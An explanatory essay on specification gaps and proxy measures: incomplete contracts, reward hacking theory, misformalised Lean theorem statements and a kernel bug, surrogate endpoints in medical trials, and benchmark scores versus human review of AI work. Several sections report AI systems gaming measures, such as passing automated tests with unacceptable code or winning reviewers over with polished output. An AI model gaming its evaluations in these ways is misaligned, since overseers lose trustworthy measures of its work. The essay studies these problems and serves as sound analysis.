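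Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing tasks so that one person does the work that is easy to measure and another does the rest. The company could train its agent on routine refunds, where reviewers can easily check the result, and leave complicated disputes to staff on fixed salaries.

The advice to weaken rewards depends on people having other reasons to do unmeasured work, such as pride or habit. An agent that learns only from its reward has no such reasons. A smaller reward for points would not have made the CoastRunners agent finish the race, for example. A language model, however, acquires useful habits before developers train it on a particular task, and weaker rewards may help preserve them, much as a KL penalty does.

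*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the economic model to AI agents. An agent divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, and its evaluators check only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the agent's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the designers' real priorities. Wang and Huang prove that whenever λ is above zero, the agent never puts more effort into the unchecked aspects than the designers would want, and usually puts in less. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural result of limited evaluation, not a bug that developers can fix.

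Incompleteness is unavoidable in this model, but the proof doesn't show that the resulting harm is large. The harm depends heavily on how much the agent cares about unchecked aspects. Suppose there are two equally important aspects, the evaluators check one, and quality in each grows with the square root of effort. If λ is 0.5, the agent puts 80 percent of its effort into the checked aspect instead of 50 percent, but total quality falls by only about 5 percent. If λ is 0.9, total quality falls by about 23 percent.

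### Gaps in contracts and rewards

A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out exceptions that the parties probably intend, such as that the seller need not deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop and the buyer need not pay for rotten peas. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses this example to argue that a reward function is a kind of incomplete contract. A complete contract would state the reward for every action in every possible situation, and economists have long accepted that people can rarely write one.

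Definitions of complex goals stay incomplete partly because people fail to foresee some situations, and because thinking through and drafting extra terms costs money. A company can reduce both problems by spending more, but that doesn't help when some of the facts that matter can't be verified by any court or reviewer. People also leave gaps deliberately, because they expect to know more later or would prefer a court to decide. A deliberate gap in a success criterion lets the evaluator choose a convenient answer after seeing the results. The company can limit this by naming in advance an outsider to settle unclear cases.

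According to *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), a complete contract for a language model would need a correct reward for every pair of input and output. Nobody could list every pair, but a general rule can cover unlisted cases. For example, the company's rule against telling the customer anything false applies to every message the agent could write. The rule still has to be interpreted, since someone must decide whether a true but misleading statement counts as false.

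People usually manage with incomplete contracts because shared norms fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving boxes, it will knock the vase over. A human worker will walk around the vase even if their contract covers only boxes, because they know that the employer might deduct the cost from their pay or fire them, and that they would feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need a way to work out which actions a community would consider wrong, and to assign negative value to those actions.

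*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes the 2018 work as mostly a conceptual framework, which is fair, since the 2018 work contains no method for building the kind of system it calls for. Language models now provide part of what it called for. They learn a great deal about human norms from text, and most would know without a specific rule that they shouldn't read out other customers' addresses. An incomplete definition is therefore less dangerous for them than for the box-carrying robot. But a human worker also has reasons to act on the norm, while a model that knows a norm may still break it if training has rewarded it for doing so.

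### When people disagree about the goal

The discussion so far has assumed that there is a true objective, even if nobody could write it down, but sometimes there isn't one. Suppose two people live in the world of Neth's example. One values x and y equally, and the other values x three times as much as y. Starting from (3, 3), fully optimising x lowers the value for the first person from 6 to 4.25 but raises it for the second from 12 to 12.7. Measuring x and y more accurately won't settle whether x was a good proxy, because the two people disagree about how much x matters relative to y.

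Voting doesn't always settle it either. Suppose three departments rank the aims for the complaints agent like this:

| Department | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Low cost | Speed | Accuracy |
| Customer service | Speed | Accuracy | Low cost |
| Legal | Accuracy | Low cost | Speed |

Two of the three departments prefer low cost to speed, two prefer speed to accuracy, and two prefer accuracy to low cost. Whichever aim the company puts first, a majority would prefer a different one. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each department ranks the three aims consistently.

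The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank each pair of options using only people's rankings of that pair, unless it lets one person decide everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Arrow and Amartya Sen in concluding that any coherent measure of social welfare requires a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and that some people's values will inevitably lose out.

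The company can still make such a judgement and record it before testing the agent, so that customers and staff know whose priorities it adopted. That doesn't make the criterion correct, and the departments that lost may reasonably keep objecting.

Manheim gives education as an example of a goal with several conflicting parts. People want schools and universities to prepare students for jobs, encourage curiosity, produce informed citizens and help students lead satisfying lives. Many of these results appear only decades later, and measures such as grades correlate poorly with them. Manheim suggests looking for a compromise that everyone finds acceptable rather than for the best possible solution, an approach the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing.

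One way to do this is to set a minimum for each aim. If the two people in Neth's example agree that y must not fall below 2, optimising x stops at (4, 2). The first person is then no worse off than at the start, and the second gains. They have to agree on the minimum and someone has to measure y, but they don't have to agree on how much x a unit of y is worth.

Even this may be impossible when people disagree about what is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes contain urgent medical equipment and that the vase in the way is a holy object. The patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and make recovery less likely. The robot can't work out what to do from a general instruction to avoid damage or from an instruction to help the patients.

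### Limited optimisation and bounded tasks

The theorems about omitted features describe the result of optimisation that runs to completion. Neth acknowledges that they do not show how quickly the harm arrives, and that moderate optimisation of a proxy can improve things. In the table for the two-feature example, true value stays at or above its starting level until x reaches 4, when the system has achieved 80 percent of the possible gain in x. The model also assumes that the system controls everything. A complaints agent that can only send messages and issue refunds cannot drive every omitted feature to its minimum, because most of them depend on things it cannot control.

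Wang and Huang argue that every tool given to an agent adds something to check, and so does every pair of tools the agent can combine. If all pairs matter, an agent with 5 tools has 5 + 10 = 15 things to check, and an agent with 20 tools has 20 + 190 = 210. A team that can run three checks per tool would cover everything for the agent with 5 tools but only 29 percent for the agent with 20.

This counting is probably too pessimistic. A single check on the final outcome, such as whether the customer received everything the company owed, can catch errors from any combination of tools. Wang and Huang reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator is. But maximising that score would be right if it equalled the true value of the result. The risk is that the check leaves out something important. An outcome check can cover a lot at once, but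 it can miss damage elsewhere, such as when an agent pays the right refund but leaks the customer's bank details.

Whether a definition can be complete depends on both how simple the task is and what the system can affect. If a program can only return a list, two conditions fully define a correct sort: the output contains exactly the items in the input, and they are in order. If an agent with access to a company's servers does the sorting, the same two conditions leave out almost everything the company cares about, because the agent could meet both and still delete the customer database.

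## Formal specifications and machine-checked proofs

Two conditions were enough to define a correct sort because the program could only return a list. Mathematicians can restrict an AI system in a similar way by accepting only proofs written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from Lean's axioms and results already proved. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is a theorem, regardless of how the system found the proof.

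When a team keeps the best-scoring of 10,000 draft answers, errors in the scoring program affect which draft wins. A correct proof-checking kernel rejects every faulty proof, so a system can't improve its chance of getting one accepted by submitting 10,000 attempts instead of a single attempt.

The kernel itself can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 and made Lean accept a very short bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A system that searches hard for proofs the kernel will accept might also find such a bug. The next version of Lean fixes this one, and anyone can recheck old proofs with that version.

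Even a perfect kernel checks only the formal statement. Someone still has to make sure that the statement means what mathematicians intended.

### Turning a conjecture into a formal statement

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean it could look like this:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h1 : 2 < n) (h2 : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n = p + q := by
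  sorry
```

The brackets in the first line contain the assumptions that n is a natural number, greater than 2 and even. The second line contains the conclusion that there are primes p and q whose sum is n. The word "sorry" marks where the proof should go.

If a formal statement of Goldbach's conjecture omits the assumption that n is greater than 2, it is false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. If it instead omits the requirement that q is prime, it is trivial, because any n above 2 is the sum of 2 and n − 2. A system could prove that version at once without making progress on the conjecture.

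*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 formal statements hosted by Google DeepMind, including its errors. In one problem, the mathematician Ben Green takes two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members, and asks whether some number from one set plus some number from the other must be composite (a product of smaller numbers). Green meant the question for large N but did not say so, and an early formal version covered every N from 1 upwards. When N is 1, both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime, so the answer is trivially no.

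Lean's conventions cause other errors. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers. It also gives every polynomial a coefficient for each power of x, with zeros above the highest power that occurs. One contributor defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one in which all these coefficients are odd. Since 0 is even, no polynomial qualified, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been trivially true.

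The collection's maintainers have fixed 291 faulty statements. In 48 percent of them, the contributor had misrepresented the source, for example by dropping a hypothesis, and in another 35 percent the contributor had misunderstood how Lean represents something. In 16 cases the source itself was wrong.

### How often formal statements are wrong

Those 291 errors are only the ones that somebody noticed. An audit of 100 statements, sampled at random from those that were not open problems, found that at least 14 did not match their sources. Seven had changed slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, and four were impossible to prove. The other three were weaker than intended, so a system could be credited with a success for proving one of them without proving the original.

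Careful experts make such errors too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people formalised 50 theorems from a leading journal by hand and reviewed the results. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the formal statements. In another seven cases, the models found that the published theorem was false as written because it omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one. The risk probably varies by subject. *OEIS Open* (2026) argues that it is relatively low for conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which do not depend on long chains of definitions.

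An error that makes a formal statement false at least causes the search for a proof to fail, but an error that makes the statement too weak gives no warning, because the search succeeds. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of statistics, calls a successful proof of a misformalised goal its most dangerous failure. Its three examples are milder, because each statement was false and the AI kept reporting that it could not finish the proof. However, the AI proposed ever more drastic rewrites instead of questioning the statement, and a person eventually found the errors by constructing counterexamples.

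People can learn a lot by attacking a formal statement before they rely on it, just as a company can by training an agent hard against a draft definition. The maintainers of the DeepMind collection regularly run automated provers on its statements, and the resulting proofs and disproofs mostly reveal faulty statements. More than a third of the collection consists of small tests and supporting results, many of which check that a definition gives the right answer in known cases. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) used two AI reviewers for each of 200 statements. One compared the statement with its source clause by clause, and the other looked for an easy proof or disproof that exploited the wording. After repairs to 22 statements, the reviewers still reported minor problems in 61 but nothing they thought had to be fixed.

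### Erdős problems 124 and 728

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, now numbered on a public website. In late November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave problem 124 to Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, and within hours it had produced a proof in Lean. Nguyễn (2025) opened an online discussion, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, in which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem had to confirm first that the formal statement was correct.

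The formal statement contained an unintended assumption, but Aristotle's proof did not use it. The more serious fault was in the original problem. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Alexeev believed that the formal statement faithfully captured the problem on the website, or a slightly stronger one. That is compatible with Tao's explanation, since the website's wording was itself easier than the problem Erdős had in mind. Aristotle proved the statement it was given, and the error was in how people had stated the problem.

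Problem 728 is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Both a and b must be larger than a certain fraction of n, and a + b must exceed n by more than a certain multiple of log n. The original wording set no upper limit on that excess, so anyone could choose a = n, which makes the two products identical, and make b as large as necessary. The maintainers of the DeepMind collection ruled out such easy answers by adding an upper limit, also a multiple of log n.

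*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) presents a proof, found by Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, about a logarithmic gap of this kind. According to the paper, this is the first Erdős problem that mathematicians regard as fully resolved by an AI system working autonomously. The problem as originally worded would have been almost trivial to solve.

### The Navier–Stokes prize problem

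The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether smooth three-dimensional flows always stay smooth or can "blow up", with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The current version of the official description, Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022), requires a proof of any one of four statements, to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem".

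Statement A is that a smooth flow always stays smooth if no outside force acts on the fluid. Statement C is that for some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force, no smooth solution with limited energy lasts for all time. B and D are the corresponding statements for flows that repeat in space.

A and C could both be true, because a fluid might break down under some forces and always stay smooth without one. A blowup that needs a force would therefore prove C but leave A undecided. A blowup without any force would refute A and also prove C, since a force of zero counts as smooth.

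On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof of C and D. It shows that when a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest, the fluid's speed can grow without limit while its energy stays bounded. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and that another model formalised it in Lean in 17 more. OpenAI had suggested A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so the agents did not switch to an easier question on their own. For its success criterion, OpenAI used the existing formal statement from the DeepMind collection, with only technical changes such as notation.

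Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) quotes Fefferman as "thrilled that the problem was solved". The Clay Mathematics Institute was more cautious, saying in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had apparently been settled and that the institute would deliberately take its time with the evaluation.

Other mathematicians thought the more important question was still open. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the mathematician Luis Silvestre considered the prize problem settled, but not "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations". Most experts want to know whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion, without a carefully designed outside force. Three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method could not answer this, because the blowup disappears when the force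 is removed. Diego Córdoba, who had developed the underlying approach with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, defended using a force, arguing that all known fluids are under some outside force.

Fefferman's text explicitly allows a force and sets exact conditions on it, so the forced version was not an oversight like the missing limit in problem 728, although the journalist Howlett calls it a loophole. Mathematicians disagreed about which question mattered most, and some would choose a different one. The lecture notes *Navier--Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026) associate the mathematician Olga Ladyzhenskaya with an emphasis on whether the equations determine a unique flow, which a blowup alone does not settle.

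Tao (2026) announced on 20 November, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they had done the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Both proofs have Lean versions. For Navier–Stokes, Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at different scales, then proved that an exact solution exists near it.

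The wording of the prize therefore affected which result counted first, but OpenAI's proof was still a major result. Fefferman had listed the statements separately, so mathematicians could also disagree about the importance of C and still agree on whether OpenAI had proved it.

However, mathematicians want understanding from a proof as well as certainty. Tao also reports that Alpöge, using an internal AI model, has produced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture related to prime numbers. The proof exists only as an enormous Lean file, and Tao expects people to need some time to digest it. A proof checker cannot measure the "waves of new human understanding" that the Clay Mathematics Institute hopes will come from the Navier–Stokes work.

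### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar kind of checking for AI systems that act in the world. Their proposal has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

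They argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for dangerous systems. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A proof could cover every input that the world model allows, including those no tester has thought of.

As with the Zave–Jackson formula, a proof's conclusion is only as reliable as its assumptions about the world. If a proof about the Airbus in Warsaw had assumed that an aircraft on the runway always compresses both landing-gear legs, the proof would have been valid, but the assumption was false and the aircraft would still have run off the end of the runway. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the world model to cover every relevant future effect and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution.

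Dalrymple and colleagues treat specification as a separate problem because a verifier cannot check whether a specification matches what people want. They worry about advanced AI partly because what people specify tends to differ substantially from what they intend. For example, to require that a system never take an action that may plausibly cause a person harm, somebody has to define "harm" and "cause" mathematically. Researchers have proposed definitions, but neither word is easy to formalise in general. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over many, which a system could partly learn. Several specifications can fill each other's gaps, unless they all leave out the same thing. The paper also argues that society should ideally decide collectively how much risk is acceptable.

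The company with the complaints agent could probably get a proof that the agent never refunds a customer more than their recorded payments. The specification would be about one line long, and the proof would hold however hard the agent searched for a way around it. The proof would not show that the records were correct. A proof that the agent never misleads anyone is much less realistic, because nobody has a formal definition of "mislead" that covers everything a person might write.

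Experts made mistakes in 11 of 50 formal statements even though mathematics has unusually precise definitions. A specification of harm would be longer and vaguer, so it would probably have more errors. If it has a 20 percent chance of omitting something serious and the proof has an independent 1 percent chance of being faulty, the chance of at least one problem is 20.8 percent. Perfect proof checking would reduce that to 20 percent. Removing errors from the proof is much more useful for the refund limit, whose whole specification people can read in a few seconds.

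## Testing whether a measure tracks the outcome

Once the company has written down what "solved" means, it can test how well closed tickets track solved complaints. Reviewers check a sample of complaints against the definition, and the company compares their verdicts with the closures. Medical researchers have done similar checks for decades, because they often replace the outcome patients care about, such as survival, with a *surrogate endpoint* that is quicker to measure, such as blood pressure or tumour size.

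Using a surrogate measure can make a trial much shorter. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) estimates that in one type of early breast cancer, it takes about 13 years for 20 percent of patients to die, but only about 6 years for 20 percent to have died or had the cancer return. A trial could use the second measure and finish in about half the time, provided that treatments that delay the cancer's return also delay death.

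### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress extra beats, expecting them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they did. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial's patients had survived a heart attack between 6 days and 2 years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress entered the main comparison, so the drugs had already improved the surrogate measure, the number of extra beats.

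Researchers randomly assigned 755 patients to one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 to a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of 10 months, 63 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 on the placebo (3.5 percent). Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs should have prevented, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo. The researchers stopped both drugs early and continued with a third, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* explains that they soon stopped that too, because too many patients died of heart problems in the first two weeks and a long-term benefit looked unlikely.

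Fainting, heart failure, further heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm problems were about equally common in both groups, so adding them to the count of extra beats would not have revealed the danger. The researchers found it by counting deaths, but they could not explain the excess.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Extra heartbeats really did predict death, but at least three causal patterns can be involved when a treatment changes a surrogate:

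- *Mediation:* drug → fewer extra beats → fewer deaths.
- *Common cause:* heart damage → extra beats, and heart damage → deaths.
- *Direct effect:* drug → deaths, without going through the extra beats.

Suppressing extra heartbeats with a drug saves lives only if the beats contribute to deaths. Extra beats and deaths will also be correlated if heart damage causes both, even if the beats are harmless. Suppose that half of 1,000 heart attack survivors have badly damaged hearts. Of these, 80 percent have frequent extra beats and 10 percent will die within a year. Of the rest, 20 percent have frequent extra beats and 2 percent will die within a year. If the beats do no harm, 42 of the 500 patients with frequent extra beats will die, compared with 18 of the 500 without them.

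In this example, patients with extra beats have more than twice the predicted risk, but a drug that removed all the extra beats would prevent no deaths. If the drug also caused a fatal rhythm in another 15 of the 500 patients who took it, deaths in that group would rise from 42 to 57, even though the drug would be a complete success by the surrogate measure.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test for surrogates in 1989. By his definition, a surrogate is valid if a test for no treatment effect on the surrogate is also a valid test for no effect on the true outcome. This leads to three conditions:

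1. The surrogate predicts the outcome.
2. When the treatment changes the surrogate, the average outcome changes too.
3. For patients with the same surrogate values, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, give the third condition as an equation, which in simplified notation is

λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S),

where λ is the rate of deaths at time t, S is the surrogate up to that time, and Z is the treatment. Under this condition, two patients with the same number of extra beats would face the same risk of death whether or not they were taking the drug. If fewer extra beats also meant a lower risk, the patients on the drugs should have died less often. They died more often, so extra beats fail the test.

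*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but not very useful in practice. To check the third condition, researchers have to follow patients until they know the true outcome, so the surrogate saves no time in that trial. Failing to detect a remaining treatment effect also doesn't prove that there is none. Even a surrogate that meets the criteria may not be causal. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the underlying model leaves out common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, such as the heart damage in the example.

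### Comparing effects across trials

In a later approach, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on both the surrogate and the true outcome in each of many trials. If treatments with larger effects on the surrogate reliably have larger effects on the outcome, researchers can use the surrogate to predict a new treatment's effect on the outcome. They usually report the strength of this relationship as R², the share of the variation in outcome effects that surrogate effects account for.

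A surrogate can be excellent for predicting individual patients' outcomes but useless for comparing treatments. Some people with breast cancer take drugs before surgery, and in some of them no cancer can then be found in the tissue that surgeons remove. Buyse and colleagues discuss an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, in which patients with no detectable cancer had relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across the trials, a treatment's effect on how many patients had no detectable cancer barely predicted its effect on relapses and other serious events (R² = 0.03).

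Shared causes may explain some of this, since a less aggressive cancer is both easier to clear and less likely to return. Doctors may also respond to the surrogate by giving stronger treatment after surgery to patients who still have cancer. Those patients then catch up, and the better first treatment loses some of its advantage. The 12 trials compared very different treatments, so an R² of 0.03 may be too low for any one type of drug. Surrogates sometimes do well on this test, and R² was 0.85 for the breast cancer measure that could halve the length of a trial.

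The company can run the same kind of test on its complaints agent by trying several versions and measuring whether those that close more tickets also solve more complaints. It needs this test even though the complaints in closed tickets are probably more likely to be solved than those in open ones, because that is a correlation among individual tickets, like the one among individual patients.

Suppose each 10-percentage-point rise in the closure rate goes with a 5-point rise in the share of complaints solved, and the prediction for a single version is accurate to within 4 points. A new version would have to raise the closure rate by at least 8 points before the company could be confident that it solved any more complaints. Statisticians call this minimum the *surrogate threshold effect*. If the relationship is weak, the minimum may be larger than any rise in closures the company could hope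 for, which would make closures useless for choosing a version.

### Automated tests and human maintainers

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI model writes a code change, which passes if it satisfies a set of automated tests. In real projects, maintainers decide whether to accept a change. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the two standards.

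METR had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written changes, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. Maintainers sometimes disagree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68 percent of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50 percent. The adjusted acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below the automated scores on average.

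The adjustment adds uncertainty because the 68 percent comes from only 47 human-written changes. Its margin of error is about 13 points, which METR's confidence intervals leave out. The published averages imply a gap of about 16 points if maintainers really accept 55 percent of such changes, and about 30 points if they accept 81 percent. In either case, the automated tests passed too many changes, but they rarely rejected valid ones. In a small, non-random check of failed changes for 27 problems, maintainers found a valid change for only one problem.

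Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy, but others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the problem at all. METR also estimated how long a task each model could complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need:

| Model | By automated tests | By maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
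| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

This is a small version of the comparison across trials. GPT-5 ranked second on the tests but tied for last in the maintainers' assessments, and METR found its code quality much weaker than the Claude models'. Five models are too few to estimate an R², and METR warns that the individual times are unstable. Still, a developer who chose between these models on test scores alone could easily have chosen badly.

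METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work in response to comments, and better prompting might have fixed many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without some of their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the changes written by humans. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the 24 points should not be applied to models from late 2026.

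In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that people do at Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which the best models scored 65 percent on average against checklists for such tasks. A score like that could mean that about two-thirds of the work was ready to use, or that none of it was.

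### The Remote Labor Index

Researchers can also build a measure around the outcome from the start. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of the projects took a person more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the same instructions and files as the freelancer did. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score is the share of projects on which the majority considers the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

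The researchers first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that a design could satisfy the checklist and still look unprofessional. An overall judgement is harder to define but closer to what a client would decide.

The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Some of that rise probably came from giving the agents better software, more time and bigger budgets. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model of that name had reached 41.3 percent by November.

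Even this index does not fully measure the intended outcome. It leaves out projects that involve talking to clients or working in a team, and covers 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. That was practical, but such work can look fine on delivery and later turn out to be useless, so the index provides the least evidence about cases where acceptance is a poor proxy for value. The evaluators were not the clients, and they spent an average of 11.4 minutes judging each piece of work.

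The evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time in the first round, but this figure gives little idea of how well they handle close decisions. Nearly all of the work was unacceptable, and two people who each accepted a random 3 percent of it would also agree about 94 percent of the time. Close decisions matter much more now that the best model succeeds on two projects in five. The researchers expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

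### Errors in the outcome label

Deaths are easy to count correctly, but an evaluator can be wrong about what a client would accept, and the company's reviewers can be wrong about whether a complaint is solved. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y* for the outcome people care about and Y for the label in the data. For example, a court may want to know who will commit another crime but only have records of who was arrested again.

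A model that predicts the label Y perfectly can still predict the outcome Y* poorly. Testing the model on new data does not reveal this, because the new data contain the same kind of label. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people making decisions with the help of AI predictions and found that 66 treated the label as if it were the outcome.

Labels can also mislead when they depend on earlier decisions. If staff give extra help with serious complaints, the records may show that serious complaints usually end well, and a model trained on those records could learn that serious complaints need no extra help. Sometimes the label is missing, as when a judge keeps someone in jail and nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. People often base these decisions on things that never enter the records, which makes the errors hard to correct.

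One way to look for such problems is the *oracle test*, in which people imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what would still worry them. A model that predicted re-arrest perfectly, for instance, would reproduce any tendency of the police to arrest some groups more often for the same behaviour. Another method is to train a model on one label and check whether it also predicts other labels that should be related to the same outcome. This can expose a bad label, unless the other labels share its faults.

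A *sensitivity analysis* asks how large the label errors would have to be to change the conclusion. The company's criterion requires the agent's share of solved complaints to be at least 5 points higher than the human team's. Suppose both really solve 80 percent, and reviewers wrongly mark 5 percent of solved complaints as unsolved. They also mark 10 percent of the human team's unsolved complaints as solved, but because the agent writes such polished and confident messages, they make that mistake with 35 percent of the agent's. The measured shares are then:

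- human team: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 78 percent
- agent: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 83 percent

The agent would meet the criterion without being any better. Checking more complaints would not help, because the error is in the reviewers' verdicts. Hiding which group each complaint came from would not help if reviewers are reacting to the writing. The company could instead have a second team investigate some of the "solved" complaints from each group more thoroughly, by phoning every customer and tracing every payment. If that team overturned many more of the agent's "solved" verdicts than of the other group's, the company would know not to rely on the first reviewers' comparison.

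### Repeating the check

A validated measure can stop predicting the outcome even if nobody tries to game it. For advanced bowel cancer, an analysis of 10 trials found that a drug's effect on the time before the cancer got worse predicted its effect on survival almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues link the fall to the arrival of more treatments for patients whose cancer had got worse, which weakened the first drug's link to survival.

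AI models change much faster than cancer care. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it accepted about as much of four older models' work as human evaluators had, roughly 3 percent. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
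| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking relative progress. But if a developer had set the success criterion at 15 percent, the judge would have passed both models when human evaluators would have failed them. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice this. The center thinks AI judges fail partly because they are not good enough at using the software needed to do so.

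Another possible reason is that the newer models worked with an AI critic and revised each piece of work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. This may have favoured work that looks good to an AI reviewer, whether or not a client would accept it. If so, the judge's scores rose partly because the work had been optimised against a similar measure, even though nobody had trained the models on the judge itself.

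Training on the measure would make the problem worse, because a correlation covers only behaviour that people have already observed, as the cars blocking the motorway ramps showed. Suppose that, while the agent has no incentive to close tickets, the company finds that 90 percent of closed tickets are solved. If it then starts rewarding closures, the 90 percent figure applies only to the old agent, so reviewers need to check a fresh sample from the new one, and check again after each round of training. If the company starts training the agent on the reviewers' verdicts, those verdicts become the target, and the second team has to repeat its slower investigations too.

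## Telling the system what outcome is intended

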